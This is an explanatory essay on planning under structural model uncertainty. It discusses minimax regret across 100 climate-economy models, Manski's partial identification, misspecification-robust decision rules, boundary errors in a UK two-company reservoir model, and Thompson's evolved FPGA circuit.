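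*GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman 2010) focuses mainly on extreme outcomes. Weitzman compared two probability distributions for climate sensitivity, both set to give a 50% chance of more than 3 °C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5 °C. The chance of 10 °C or more was less than one in a million with a thin-tailed normal distribution and 1.4% with a fat-tailed one. Little in the evidence can settle which distribution is right. A fat tail alone changes little if the damage function is mild, since a 1.4% chance of losing 19% of output is an expected loss of under 0.3%. Weitzman therefore varied the damage function and the tail together, and found that the usual choices could greatly understate the value of keeping emissions down.

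The equations for economic growth may be wrong too. Cooke (2012), in *Model Uncertainty in Economic Impacts of Climate Change*, tested DICE's growth equations by holding population and technology constant and cutting the world's capital to one dollar. Within 60 years, the simulated economy was indistinguishable from one that had started with ten times today's capital. In DICE, warming reduces output but does not destroy capital directly, so capital can never shrink faster than it wears out. Even at 20 °C of warming, which would make life as we know it impossible, the damage formula leaves 47% of the output that the same capital and workers would produce without warming.

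Cooke built an alternative model in which each degree of warming takes half a percentage point off annual growth, so the economy shrinks when warming exceeds 6 °C. World output rose from $68 trillion to about $300 trillion, but had fallen to $40 trillion after 500 years. Cooke held emissions per dollar of output constant, although they have a good chance of falling, so the result is not a forecast. When he let them fall at various rates, output sometimes collapsed and sometimes kept growing. The exercise shows that whether a model's results include a possible collapse can depend on an equation that most analysts never vary.

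Pindyck sets out modellers' replies. Every model simplifies, and economists routinely use simplified models. Governments need some figure, and experts who give one without a formal model rely on a mental one that nobody else can inspect. Modellers have also added many of the missing mechanisms, as the 147 studies show. When critics attacked one set of estimates for climate tipping points as far too low, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Keen et al* that the evidence was highly uncertain, but an estimate could be informative even if it was probably a lower bound.

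I find the modellers persuasive on this last point, because a lower bound of $50 is enough to justify a policy that costs $30 a tonne. It can't show that a policy is safe, since the missing harm could be of any size. Pindyck's claim that random sampling teaches us nothing is right about damage at 6 or 10 °C, but too sweeping for the models as a whole. For example, the 2018 study usefully showed that productivity growth contributes far more to the uncertainty about emissions than population does.

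Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), a team that includes economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, compared statistical studies of how warming affects American GDP. When they applied the same projections of climate and economic growth to all the studies, the estimated losses for 2100 were lower and closer together than the published ones. Some of the apparent disagreement about equations therefore came from different inputs. The comparison covers only GDP in one country, so it cannot settle the argument about lost ecosystems or global catastrophe.

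Pindyck would assess catastrophes without the large models. He suggests that economists and climate scientists agree on a plausible range of disasters, expressed as a percentage loss of the world's productive capital, and attach rough probabilities to them, much as analysts judged the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. They could then calculate how much it would be worth paying to avoid these disasters. This approach allows for a collapse whose causes nobody can yet write down as equations. But the result rests openly on judgement, and it doesn't show which mechanism a planner should watch for.

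## A hundred climate-economy models and one choice of policy

A government has to choose one climate policy even when climate-economy models disagree. It could trust a single model or average the results of many. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) instead combined published components into 100 models, worked out the best policy for each, and looked for the policy that would be the least costly mistake if the government had believed the wrong model. This is a form of robust decision making, like the California water study, except that the states of the world differ in their equations rather than only in their numbers.

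### Building the hundred models

Each model has four parts, or modules, and the team had two or five versions of each.

| Module | Versions | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Population, economy and emissions | 5 | Five standard scenarios for a world without new climate policy, from sustainable growth to heavy use of fossil fuels |
| Climate | 2 | FaIR and SNEASY, two simple models that turn emissions into warming |
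| Cost of cutting emissions | 2 | Whether people can remove more carbon dioxide than they emit after 2050, or only after 2100 |
| Damage | 5 | Four formulas subtract a share of each year's output; one changes the rate of economic growth |

Each combination is one structure, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 structures. Most modules also have uncertain settings. FaIR alone comes with 93,995 sets of plausible settings. The team sampled these settings within each structure and averaged the results.

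A policy here is a path of emission cuts from 2020 to 2300. For each of the 100 structures, the team searched for the path with the highest expected welfare, subject to limits on how fast emissions can fall. They then ran each of the 100 resulting policies in all 100 structures, which gave 10,000 results.

### Minimax regret on a small table

The team compared the policies by regret, as Groves and Lempert did in the water study. If C(x, s) is the total cost of policy x in state of the world s, then

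regret of x in s = C(x, s) − the lowest cost that any policy achieves in s.

Under the minimax regret rule, a planner finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed the rule in 1951.

The table applies it to three invented policies and three invented structures. Each entry is the cost of cutting emissions plus the cost of climate damage, in trillions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

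| Policy | Mild damage | Moderate damage | Damage to growth | Largest regret | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 30 (0) | 60 (10) | 160 (70) | 70 | 83.3 |
| Medium cuts | 34 (4) | 50 (0) | 110 (20) | 20 | 64.7 |
| Fast cuts | 47 (17) | 62 (12) | 90 (0) | 17 | 66.3 |

Fast cuts have a maximum regret of 17, the lowest of the options, so a planner who follows the rule chooses them. A planner who weights the three structures equally and minimises average cost chooses medium cuts.

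The minimax regret rule doesn't account for how likely each structure is. Suppose the planner gives mild damage a 90% chance of being right, moderate damage 9% and damage to growth 1%. The expected cost is then 34 for slow cuts, 36 for medium cuts and 49 for fast cuts, yet the rule still selects fast cuts. Rennels and colleagues object to equal weights because experts sometimes have reason to think one structure is more likely than another. Their objection is fair, but it also applies to minimax regret, which uses no weights at all.

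### Zero emissions by 2050

Under the policy that the team selected, net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero in 2050 and quickly become negative. The fastest of the other candidates reaches zero in 2040, but about 80% do so only after 2050 and 30% only after 2100.

For comparison, the team calculated the policy that maximises average welfare when all 100 structures have equal weight. It reaches zero almost thirty years later than the minimax regret policy.

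Under the selected policy, peak warming averages 2.2 °C above pre-industrial levels and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6 °C across the 100 structures. Over all 10,000 combinations of policy and structure, it averages 2.6 °C and ranges from 1.8 to 5 °C. The selected policy therefore lowers the maximum much more than the average. But each of these temperatures is an average over the uncertain settings within a structure, so warming could exceed 2.6 °C if the climate is unusually sensitive. The averaging also means that the planner is cautious about uncertainty between structures but not within them, even though the climateprediction.net experiment found a very wide range of climate sensitivities within one structure.

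Rennels and colleagues explain the result by the fact that emitting too much leads to more regret than emitting too little. For each combination, they compared total emissions under the policy with the best total for that structure. When the policy's total was too high by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon (about 1.8 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide), average regret was about four times as high as when it was too low by the same amount, and maximum regret was about fifteen times as high. A planner who wants to avoid the largest regrets will therefore cut emissions too fast rather than too slowly.

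To check whether the result depends on focusing on the worst case, the team also picked the candidate with the lowest average regret. It also reaches zero emissions in 2050, although its emissions become negative several decades later. Rennels and colleagues conclude that the form of regret matters little for the next few decades.

This check is weaker than it looks. The lowest achievable cost in a structure is the same whichever policy the government adopts, so ranking policies by average regret is the same as ranking them by average cost. In the small table, medium cuts come first on both. The equal-weight policy has the lowest average cost by definition, and it reaches zero almost thirty years later. The two dates probably differ because the team chose the equal-weight policy from all feasible paths, but chose the policy with the lowest average regret from only the 100 candidates. Searching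 all feasible paths for the lowest average regret should give the later date. The 2050 result therefore seems to depend on worst-case regret, or on the list of candidates, more than the team suggests.

The list also limits the main result. It includes only policies that are best for some structure, so it may leave out compromises that are not best for any. Suppose that in the small table the government could choose cuts halfway between medium and fast, at costs halfway between theirs. The regrets would be 10.5, 6 and 10, so the largest would be well below the 17 for fast cuts. The list would still omit this compromise because it is not the best policy for any structure.

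### The modules behind the result

The damage and socioeconomic modules account for most of the pattern. Regret is highest when the government has cut emissions slowly and warming has a lasting effect on economic growth. A policy designed for the most sustainable socioeconomic scenario makes only small cuts, because emissions are already low there, and it does great harm if the economy develops differently.

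Only one of the five damage modules includes lasting damage to growth, so such damage appears in 20 of the 100 structures. That module comes from a 2015 study by Marshall Burke and others, who estimated how productivity varies with temperature and found that it peaks at about 13 °C, so that warming helps cold countries and hurts hot ones.

Without a limit, countries such as Mongolia and Finland could gain thousands of times their expected output in this module within the period studied, and by the twenty-second century such gains would outweigh the catastrophic losses in hot countries. Rennels and colleagues therefore capped each country's gain at 500% of its expected output, where some earlier studies had used 100%. Some cap was necessary, but the structures behind the highest regrets now depend partly on a limit that the modellers chose.

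The team also tried a higher discount rate. The policies generally became less strict, but the selected one still involved rapid cuts and the asymmetry remained.

Rennels and colleagues acknowledge what their study leaves out. The candidate policies are fixed at the start, so the government in the model never learns or changes course. The study does not treat climate tipping points as a structural uncertainty, although its sea-level component does represent rapid loss of Antarctic ice. Both versions of the abatement module use the same basic cost formula from DICE, with some uncertain parameters, and differ only in when negative emissions become possible. The team wanted more variety but found few published cost functions that would fit its framework.

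### How one more structure can change the choice

These omissions could push the result in either direction. In the small table, slow, medium and fast emissions cuts cost 10, 20 and 35, and climate damage makes up the rest of each total. Suppose a fourth structure has moderate damage but cuts cost twice as much, giving totals of 70, 70 and 97. Suppose a fifth has a tipping point that only fast cuts avoid, giving totals of 260, 220 and 95.

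| Policy | Largest regret in the first three | Regret if cuts cost double | Regret with the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 70 | 0 | 165 |
| Medium cuts | 20 | 0 | 125 |
| Fast cuts | 17 | 27 | 0 |

With three structures, the rule leads to fast cuts. Adding the fourth raises the largest regret of fast cuts to 27, so the choice changes to medium cuts, whose largest regret is 20. Adding the fifth raises the largest regret of medium cuts to 125, so the choice changes back to fast cuts.

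The tipping point has no effect on the calculation until someone adds it to the list, even if it is real, and the omitted effect may be large. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Cai and two colleagues added five interacting tipping risks to a version of DICE, including the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the death of the Amazon rainforest. The initial social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold.

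Minimax regret has one advantage over averaging when many models are near-copies of one another, as in the large families of climate models. Adding a second copy of a structure changes the average but not any policy's largest regret. With two copies of the growth-damage structure, the average cost would be 76 for medium cuts and about 72 for fast cuts, so the equal-weight choice would switch to fast cuts even though the second copy adds no new information.

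The disadvantage is that a single extreme model can decide the outcome, so it depends heavily on who chooses the models and which ones they include.

### Several credible models without weights

The economist Charles Manski considers how to draw up such a list in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). He starts from partial identification, in which the data and the assumptions researchers can defend narrow an unknown quantity to a range but not to a single value.

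Missing data provide a simple example. Suppose a hospital knows what happened to 80% of its patients, and 60% of those recovered. The overall recovery rate is then 48% if none of the missing patients recovered and 68% if all of them did. Recruiting more patients doesn't narrow this range if the hospital keeps losing track of a fifth of them. The usual remedy is to assume that the missing patients are like the rest, which gives exactly 60%, but this assumption may be false. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

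Manski applies the same reasoning to climate models. Several models fit past observations, and scientists have no agreed way to weight them. He therefore argues that planners should keep every credible model and choose a policy that does reasonably well whichever of them is right. In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), he repeats an earlier proposal to stop combining many climate models into a single forecast.

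Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) made that proposal in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*. They took six climate models, found the best policy for each, and applied minimax regret to the six policies. The economic part of their model had only one structure.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, paired six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year. This gave 42 pairs and 43 policies, including one of doing nothing. The results pointed to a fairly low rate of 2%. For most of the cost and damage settings they tried, the chosen policy kept warming since 1900–1910 below 2 °C.

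The method may partly explain the low rate. A loss of $1 trillion a year forever has a present value of $100 trillion at a discount rate of 1%, but only about $14 trillion at 7%. The same yearly mistake produces a much larger regret in states with low rates, so those states tend to determine the maximum regret. Disagreement about discount rates is also partly ethical, and it isn't obvious that the regrets of people with different values belong on one scale.

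Manski acknowledges that this work left out other important uncertainties, including future emissions without new policy and the shapes of the damage and abatement functions. Rennels and colleagues varied the emissions scenarios and damage functions but treated the discount rate only as a side check. Each study therefore gave little or no attention to something that mattered in the other's results.

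Minimax regret is less pessimistic than maximin, under which a planner judges each policy only by its worst outcome. In the small table with four structures, the worst total cost is 160 for slow cuts, 110 for medium cuts and 97 for fast cuts, so a maximin planner chooses fast cuts. But 90 of the 110 for medium cuts is unavoidable, because even the best policy costs that much in that structure. A minimax regret planner counts only the avoidable part of each cost and chooses medium cuts.

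Manski also shows how planners can hedge under minimax regret. Suppose treatment A cures between 50% and 60% of patients and treatment B between 30% and 90%. If every patient gets A, the largest possible regret is 90 − 50 = 40 points. If every patient gets B, it is 60 − 30 = 30 points. Giving B to 4/7 of the patients and A to the rest lowers it to about 17 points. The halfway climate policy also lowers the largest possible regret by hedging.

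The weak point in Manski's approach is the word "credible". He admits that he can't define it, and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" as believable and "believable" as credible. A planner who refuses to weight models must still decide which ones to admit, which amounts to giving each model a weight of one or zero. When some climate models warmed too much, the IPCC's assessors could reduce their influence without discarding them, but a planner using minimax regret must either leave them out or let them determine the largest regret. Refusing weights seems sensible when nobody can justify them, but it would waste information in a case like this.

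The approach also does not help with mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Manski writes that the list of possible states is a list of "known unknowns", and that decision theory does not address alternatives the planner has not conceived. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the nineteenth century that many hypotheses might fit the known facts equally well but that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" them.

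### A rule for when every listed model is wrong

Minimax regret, as these studies use it, protects a planner against choosing the wrong model from the list. A planner may also suspect that every model on the list is wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for this situation from axioms about reasonable choice.

In their framework, a model q is a probability distribution over states of the world, and Q is the set of models on the planner's list. The planner also considers any other distribution p, even if no scientific theory supports it, but at a cost that depends on its distance from the list. The value of a plan f is

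V(f) = min over p of { expected utility of f under p + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

Here c(p, q) measures how far p lies from q and is zero only when they are equal. The rule works as if an opponent picks the distribution that is worst for the plan but incurs a penalty for moving away from the listed models. If the penalty for any move were infinite, the opponent could only pick from the list, and the rule would become maximin over the listed models.

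The most convenient choice for c is relative entropy multiplied by a number λ:

c(p, q) = λ × the sum over states of p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)].

A small λ makes departures cheap, so it suits a planner who has little trust in the models. With this choice, the value can be calculated from the listed models alone:

V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ log( the average of e^(−u/λ) under q ),

where u is the utility of the plan in each state.

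Suppose a plan has utility 100 if all goes well and 0 in a disaster. The planner has one model and sets λ at 25.

| Probability of disaster in the model | Expected utility | Value under the rule | Probability of disaster in the worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 89.3 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 98.7 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99.99 | 99.9 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the first row, the planner treats the plan almost as if it had an 11% chance of disaster, although the chance in the model is 1%. This caution is sensible if the model includes the risk but understates it.

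*Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to climate policy, using fast approximations of the scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment. Planners who feared that all the models were wrong chose smaller total emissions and relied less on overshoot, which means exceeding a limit for a while and removing the excess later.

The framework can also include a probability for each model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret a 30% probability as a 30% chance that the model is the closest to the truth, because a 30% chance that it is correct makes no sense if every model is wrong.

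### Outcomes with zero probability

As the last row of the table shows, the entropy version of the rule adds no caution when the model gives the disaster a probability of exactly zero. If q(s) is zero and p(s) is not, the fraction p(s)/q(s) in the formula is infinite, which makes the penalty infinite, so the worst distribution never includes that state. Reducing λ doesn't help, because any positive number times infinity is still infinite.

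When several models are listed, the opponent can include the disaster if at least one of them gives it some probability, because the penalty depends on the nearest model. If they all give it zero probability, the disaster stays excluded, and its utility could be 0 or minus a million without changing the value of the plan.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build this exclusion into one of their axioms. If all the listed models agree that two plans have the same results with probability one, the planner must be indifferent between them. That seems reasonable for a planner who trusts the models about what is possible but doubts their probabilities, but it poorly suits someone worried about an omitted mechanism. If the only model on the list has no threshold, a plan that manages a fish stock and one that dooms it look equally good.

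Changing the penalty formula does not always make the planner account for an outcome that the listed models give zero probability. The paper also discusses the Gini index, under which the planner subtracts a multiple of the variance from expected utility. The planner calculates that variance under the listed models, so the outcome still has no effect.

Other distances do avoid the problem. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that without the axiom, c can be any statistical distance, including one that stays finite when p gives weight to a state that q rules out. Suppose the cost of moving a share ε of the probability to the disaster is 1,000 × ε². If the model puts the disaster at zero, the value of the plan is the minimum of

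100(1 − ε) + 1,000ε².

The value is lowest at ε = 0.05, where it is 97.5 instead of 100. The planner is now somewhat cautious about an outcome that is impossible in the model.

Transport distances also allow outcomes that no listed model gives, and they increase with how far the probability moves. If no listed model gives more than 5 °C of warming, moving some probability to 5.5 °C adds much less to the distance than moving the same amount to 12 °C. This suits a planner who expects surprises to lie just beyond the models' range. It would have been less suitable for the ozone hole, which was far from anything the chemists had calculated.

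### What a change of distance cannot supply

Even with a better distance, the planner can only move probability between states that someone has described. But people can describe an outcome without knowing its cause. In 1980, for example, a government could have listed "half the ozone over Antarctica disappears each spring" as a possible state and given it some probability.

However, to favour one plan over another, the government would also have needed to know how the plans differ in that state. If the loss is equally likely and equally bad with or without a ban on CFCs, adding it to the list gives no reason to ban them. Similarly, an entry such as "something unforeseen goes wrong" makes every plan look worse, but it can't help a planner choose between them unless someone has an idea of which ones would cause it.

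Ghirri and colleagues' decision problem includes a function that gives the consequence of every action in every state. The planner may doubt the probabilities of the states, but the function is fixed. Managers who relied on model A of the fish stock could use this rule to guard against a higher risk of disease than they estimate from their records. They would still expect the stock to withstand a yearly catch of a quarter of its fish, because they would be using model A to predict the consequences.

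## A British reservoir system and the choice of what to model

The hundred climate-economy models covered the whole world, so their builders didn't have to decide where the system ended, but most planners do. A water company's model either treats anything outside its boundary, such as a neighbouring company that uses the same reservoir, as a fixed assumption or leaves it out. Water researchers call doubt about where to draw this boundary contextual uncertainty.

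Dobson, Wagener and Pianosi (2019), in *How important are model structural and contextual uncertainties*, measured the effect of the choice of what to model, using a simplified model of a real reservoir system in the south-west of the UK. The assumption about cooperation with a neighbouring company changed estimated performance more than anything else they tested. The doctoral thesis behind the article gives the details (Dobson, 2018, *Uncertainty in modelling and optimising operations of reservoir systems*).

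### Two companies and a shared reservoir

The system has two reservoirs. The larger holds about 20,000 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres), and both companies draw on it. When the river is low, Company 1 releases water from this reservoir so that it can take more from the river downstream for the roughly 400,000 people it supplies. It can also pump river water up into the reservoir, at a cost. Company 2 supplies about 150,000 people from its own 5,000-megalitre reservoir, which it tops up from the shared one.

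Each company wants to keep its water shortages and pumping costs low, which makes four objectives. A plan here is an operating policy, a formula that calculates how much water to release and pump each day from the state of the system, such as the water levels. A search algorithm adjusted the numbers in the formula. Because the objectives conflict, it returned a set of policies, none of which could be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

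The companies talk regularly and make decisions together in emergencies, but they don't model the system jointly for long-term planning. Instead, each relies on agreed assumptions about what the other will do.

### Eight versions of the model

The researchers adapted a method called rival framings, which Quinn and others had devised to compare different objectives for a hydropower system in Vietnam. They picked four modelling choices and gave each a simpler and a fuller version. They built eight of the 16 possible combinations.

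| Choice | Simpler version | Fuller version | Effect on estimated performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow, demand and evaporation | Each day depends on the day before | Each day depends on the two days before | Large |
| Pump failures | None | Random breakdowns | Small |
| Extra releases for fisheries | September only | Any season except spring | Small |
| The other company | A fixed assumption about its use of the shared reservoir | Both companies modelled and run together | Largest |

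The first choice concerns how long wet and dry spells last. In outline, if x is how far a day's inflow is from normal, the fuller version is

x(today) = a × x(yesterday) + b × x(the day before) + a random term,

and the simpler version leaves out the term with b. The second choice is also structural. The last two are about the boundary, since the request for a fisheries release comes from a government agency outside the system.

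When the companies plan separately, Company 1 assumes in its model that Company 2 always takes the maximum its licence allows from the shared reservoir. Company 2 assumes in its own model that this amount is always available. Dobson calls both assumptions seemingly conservative, but only Company 1's is cautious for the company making it.

### Testing each policy in the other models

The team found the best policies under each version of the model and then ran them in other versions. If a modelling choice doesn't matter, a policy should perform about as well in the new version as in the one used to design it.

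The estimates were much less reliable for policies the companies designed separately than for policies designed jointly. Estimated pumping costs could differ by up to £200 a day, about 25% of the total. The choice of weather model had the next largest effect, and could change the estimated amount of water needed from outside the system by 2 megalitres a day. Policies designed with the simpler weather model usually did better than expected in the fuller one, which is the safer direction of error.

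A made-up example shows how the separate plans go wrong. Suppose the shared reservoir holds 100 units, Company 1 needs 60 and Company 2's licence allows 60. Company 1 assumes Company 2 will take its full 60 and leave 40, so it pumps in another 20 from the river. If Company 2 takes only 30, the pumping was unnecessary. In a drought the reservoir might hold only 50. Company 2 then can't take its 60 even if Company 1 takes nothing, and it may already have run down its own reservoir because it was counting on the shared one. Dobson found both faults in the policies designed with the separate models. Company 1's took too much from the river, and Company 2's relied too heavily on the shared reservoir.

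Modelling the companies separately also missed better plans. When Company 1 spent between £300 and £1,000 a day on pumping, jointly designed policies gave Company 2 smaller shortages at the same cost. A company cannot test a plan to coordinate with its neighbour if its model represents that neighbour only as a fixed withdrawal.

Part of this advantage comes from coordination, because a single policy that accounts for both reservoirs can do things that two separate policies cannot. The error due to the boundary is the difference between a separately designed policy's performance in its own model and its performance in the joint model. The benefit of coordination is the further difference between that joint-model performance and the performance of the best joint policy.

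The comparison also ran in only one direction, because a joint policy needs data from both companies and controls both, so the team could not run it in a model of one company. The team therefore never tested how the joint policies perform when the other company acts independently. The companies actually cooperate to a degree between the two extremes, so the 25% figure shows how large the error can be in this system, and a typical error may be smaller.

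### A known neighbour left outside the model

The companies knew about each other, shared a reservoir and had agreed what to assume. Anyone at either company could have named the missing actor, but they had no measure of how much it mattered. In the case of the ozone hole, by contrast, nobody had put the missing reactions together.

A parameter sweep could have given part of the answer. If Company 1 had varied Company 2's withdrawals from zero to the licensed maximum, some runs would have shown Company 1's policy pumping more than it needed to. But Company 2's real withdrawals depend on the level of its own reservoir, which is not in Company 1's model. The modellers have to include that reservoir to represent how Company 2's withdrawals respond to its level.

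Expert opinion was also a poor guide to which omission mattered most. Dobson surveyed water managers in the UK, Australia, South Africa and South Korea, and 14 companies replied. Few used optimisation, largely because they distrusted the models behind it. Practitioners often name pump failures as a critical omission, but adding them to the model hardly changed the choice of policy. Breakdowns made performance worse, but operators could do little about them.

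Moving the model's boundary outwards once still leaves out part of the system, because the two reservoirs belong to a larger regional network. Dobson concedes that even the most robust results could be just as uncertain if someone modelled the whole network.

### When the wrong structure cancels the gain from optimisation

Researchers often present a new search algorithm because it beats an older one by a few per cent. *Robust optimization of a water resources operation problem* (Dobson, Pianosi and Wagener, 2018) found that the potential regret from ignoring structural uncertainty could outweigh the entire benefit of using sophisticated algorithms.

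The thesis describes an experiment of this kind on the same two reservoirs, using three versions of the model. These differed in whether one day's inflow depended on earlier days and in how far the companies would let the reservoirs fall. For comparison, the team picked policies at random and kept the best of them. Policies optimised for inflows that didn't depend on earlier days did almost as badly as these random ones when the inflows did. Dobson writes that all the gains from optimisation were lost.

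That was a severe test, since a river's flow today is related to its flow yesterday. The results for the reservoir limit are easier to apply. Policies designed for a low limit did poorly when the companies insisted on the usual, higher one, but policies designed for the usual limit, which is the cautious assumption, lost little under the low one.

*Robustness and regret under structural and contextual uncertainty* (Pianosi, Dobson and Wagener, 2019) extends the idea of regret to compare whole sets of policies. Its measure is based on the range of outcomes that at least one policy in a set can match or beat. A set's regret is the part of that range it loses compared with the best set for the model being used.

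The researchers then had the algorithm optimise average performance over all three versions. In 21 repetitions, the resulting policies had no regret in 52%, 48% and 24% of cases, depending on the version used for the test. They usually had less regret than policies optimised for a single, wrong version. So a planner who can list the plausible structures may do better to optimise over all of them than to perfect a plan for one.

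But this experiment left out the choice that had mattered most, which was whether the companies cooperated. Separate companies need two policies and a joint system needs one, so no single policy could be optimised for both cases.

### How to look for a boundary error

The procedure can be used for other plans.

1. Analysts ask the people who run the system which assumptions they distrust, and who else supplies, uses or regulates it.
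2. For each doubtful choice they build a second version of the model. A crude version is enough at first, because if including a process changes nothing, its exact form is unlikely to matter.
3. They run the same plan in every version. If they are still designing the plan, they also find the best one for each version and test it in the others.
4. They look for large changes in estimated performance, and put their effort into the choices that cause them.

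They also need enough simulated weather to tell a real difference from chance. Dobson's team first decided how small a difference a manager would care about, such as £9 a day in Company 1's pumping costs, and found that detecting it took 12 million simulated days, or about 33,000 years. When they repeated the study with 30 years, a common length in the field, every modelling choice seemed to matter. A policy tested again in its own model got a different score only because the weather was different. Testing a policy twice in the same model is an easy way to catch this mistake.

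This kind of testing can take a lot of computing. Each optimisation simulated 100,000 policies for 12 million days each, more than three billion years in total. This was feasible because the model was a simple daily water balance. The number of model versions also grows quickly with the number of modelling choices. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations. An analyst who changes one choice at a time needs only 11 versions, but will miss any failure that requires two changes together.

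For many planners, the main cost is building the models. *Decision making for transformative change* (Few, Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2023) notes that teams often settle on a model at the start of a study, before it is clear what matters, and that revising it later is hard and expensive. Moving a model's boundary may also require data that another organisation must agree to share.

Sometimes a simple model is good enough. *Uncertainty decomposition to understand the influence of water systems model error* shows how to separate the error of a water-system model from uncertainty about the future climate. In the case studied, the water model contributed only about 5–15% of the total uncertainty. Analysts can estimate this error only where they have something to check the model against, so a low figure doesn't rule out a larger error under a plan that changes how the system works.

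### How often planners vary structure

Specialists in deep uncertainty treat a system's boundary as an open question, at least in their definitions. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* lists "the system and its boundaries" first among the things that the parties to a decision may not know or agree on.

In practice, studies seldom test a model's structure. Few and colleagues reviewed 44 case studies that applied these methods to infrastructure, most of them about water. About half ignored structural uncertainty. Most of the others varied a number that describes a relationship, such as its strength or a time delay. No study explicitly compared conceptions of the system that had different variables or different links between them.

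The count depends on how one separates numbers from structure. The threshold m in the fish-stock example would probably count as a number, although changing it can turn recovery into collapse. Few and colleagues acknowledge that a single parameter can have drastic effects, but they still treat such variations as part of one conception of the system. Their sample covers only infrastructure, so it provides little evidence about fields such as climate science, where comparing models is routine.

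*The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) reports that analysts largely ignore the sources of model uncertainty because they are complex to handle, and typically run a few scenarios instead. In *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and catalogued 16 software tools and 28 guides. They sorted these by tasks such as generating scenarios, generating policies and measuring robustness, but did not include building alternative models as a task.

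In *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) used emulators to test policies under thousands of settings of a power-sector model with 71 regions, but they kept the model's structure fixed. The model's investors choose between technologies by comparing lifetime costs. Critics argue that real investors look at expected profit, which would probably make wind and solar power less attractive to cautious investors. Burton and colleagues discuss this gap and say that researchers usually leave structural uncertainty to comparisons between models.

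### Several models of one problem

A group at Delft University of Technology includes such comparisons in its studies. Pruyt and colleagues, whose Ebola model had switches for different structures, argue that analysts should work with rival theories at the same time instead of waiting for experts to agree. Members of the group have also built three models of radicalisation in the Netherlands.

In *Dealing with Multiple Models in System Dynamics*, Auping, Pruyt and Kwakkel (2014) built three models of the copper system. Two were global, one working from overall trends and the other building up from the details, and the third was regional and worked from trends. They isolated the effect of structure by giving all shared parameters the same values and comparing the results run by run. The models' results were close only in runs where the copper system was stable, and the medium and large differences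 came mostly from the choice of model. If this pattern holds more widely, models will tend to disagree in the turbulent conditions that a stress test is meant to explore.

A small team can manage three models, but someone still has to think of them. In April 2026, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the methods available to energy modellers in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*. They could name no particular tool for structural uncertainty in general, "except perhaps model intercomparison". They add that such comparisons are hard to organise, include few models and can miss biases that the whole field shares.

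They do credit one method, modelling to generate alternatives, with helping in a narrower way. It looks for plans that cost slightly more than the cheapest one but differ greatly from it. If the cheapest plan turns out to depend on something the model omits, such as public opposition to new power lines, the planner has others to choose from. The method doesn't reveal the omission, so someone who knows about the opposition has to help choose.

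Elder and colleagues also suggest changing how modellers compare their work. Organisers usually give every team the same input data, so that any differences in the results must come from the models. But this hides the teams' differing judgements about which data to use and what the results mean. They propose that teams receive only the question, work without seeing one another's studies, and compare their conclusions at the end. The comparison might well show that one team drew its model's boundary too tightly.

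## Evolved circuits that used effects their designers had not modelled

In some engineering experiments, an automatic search has produced working devices that rely on processes the experimenters had not considered, whereas the water companies could name the neighbour their models left out. These searches used evolutionary algorithms, which start with random designs, score each one, and make new designs by combining the best ones and adding small random changes. They need a way to score a design but no theory of how it works.

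### A chip circuit with unconnected parts

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a search of this kind on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The chip is a grid of cells, each of which can act as a simple logic gate. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with settings that took 1,800 bits to describe. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He allowed no clock or external components, which would have made this easy. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task impossible.

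Each generation had 50 designs. A computer loaded each design onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and scored the design higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Each test took five seconds, so the 250,000 tests in 5,000 generations took about two weeks. By around generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

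Thompson then worked out which cells mattered. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value, retested the circuit, and released the cell if performance had dropped. In the end, 32 cells had to stay free. Some of these had no path of wires or gates to the output, yet fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

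He and a colleague later found that the whole circuit is still while the input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, the output correctly reflects whether the pulse lasted 50 or 500 microseconds. The unconnected cells matter because they lie along the paths of signals whose exact delays are critical. The circuit's timing of the pulse may depend on charge slowly building up in some unintended capacitance, but the two researchers could not confirm this.

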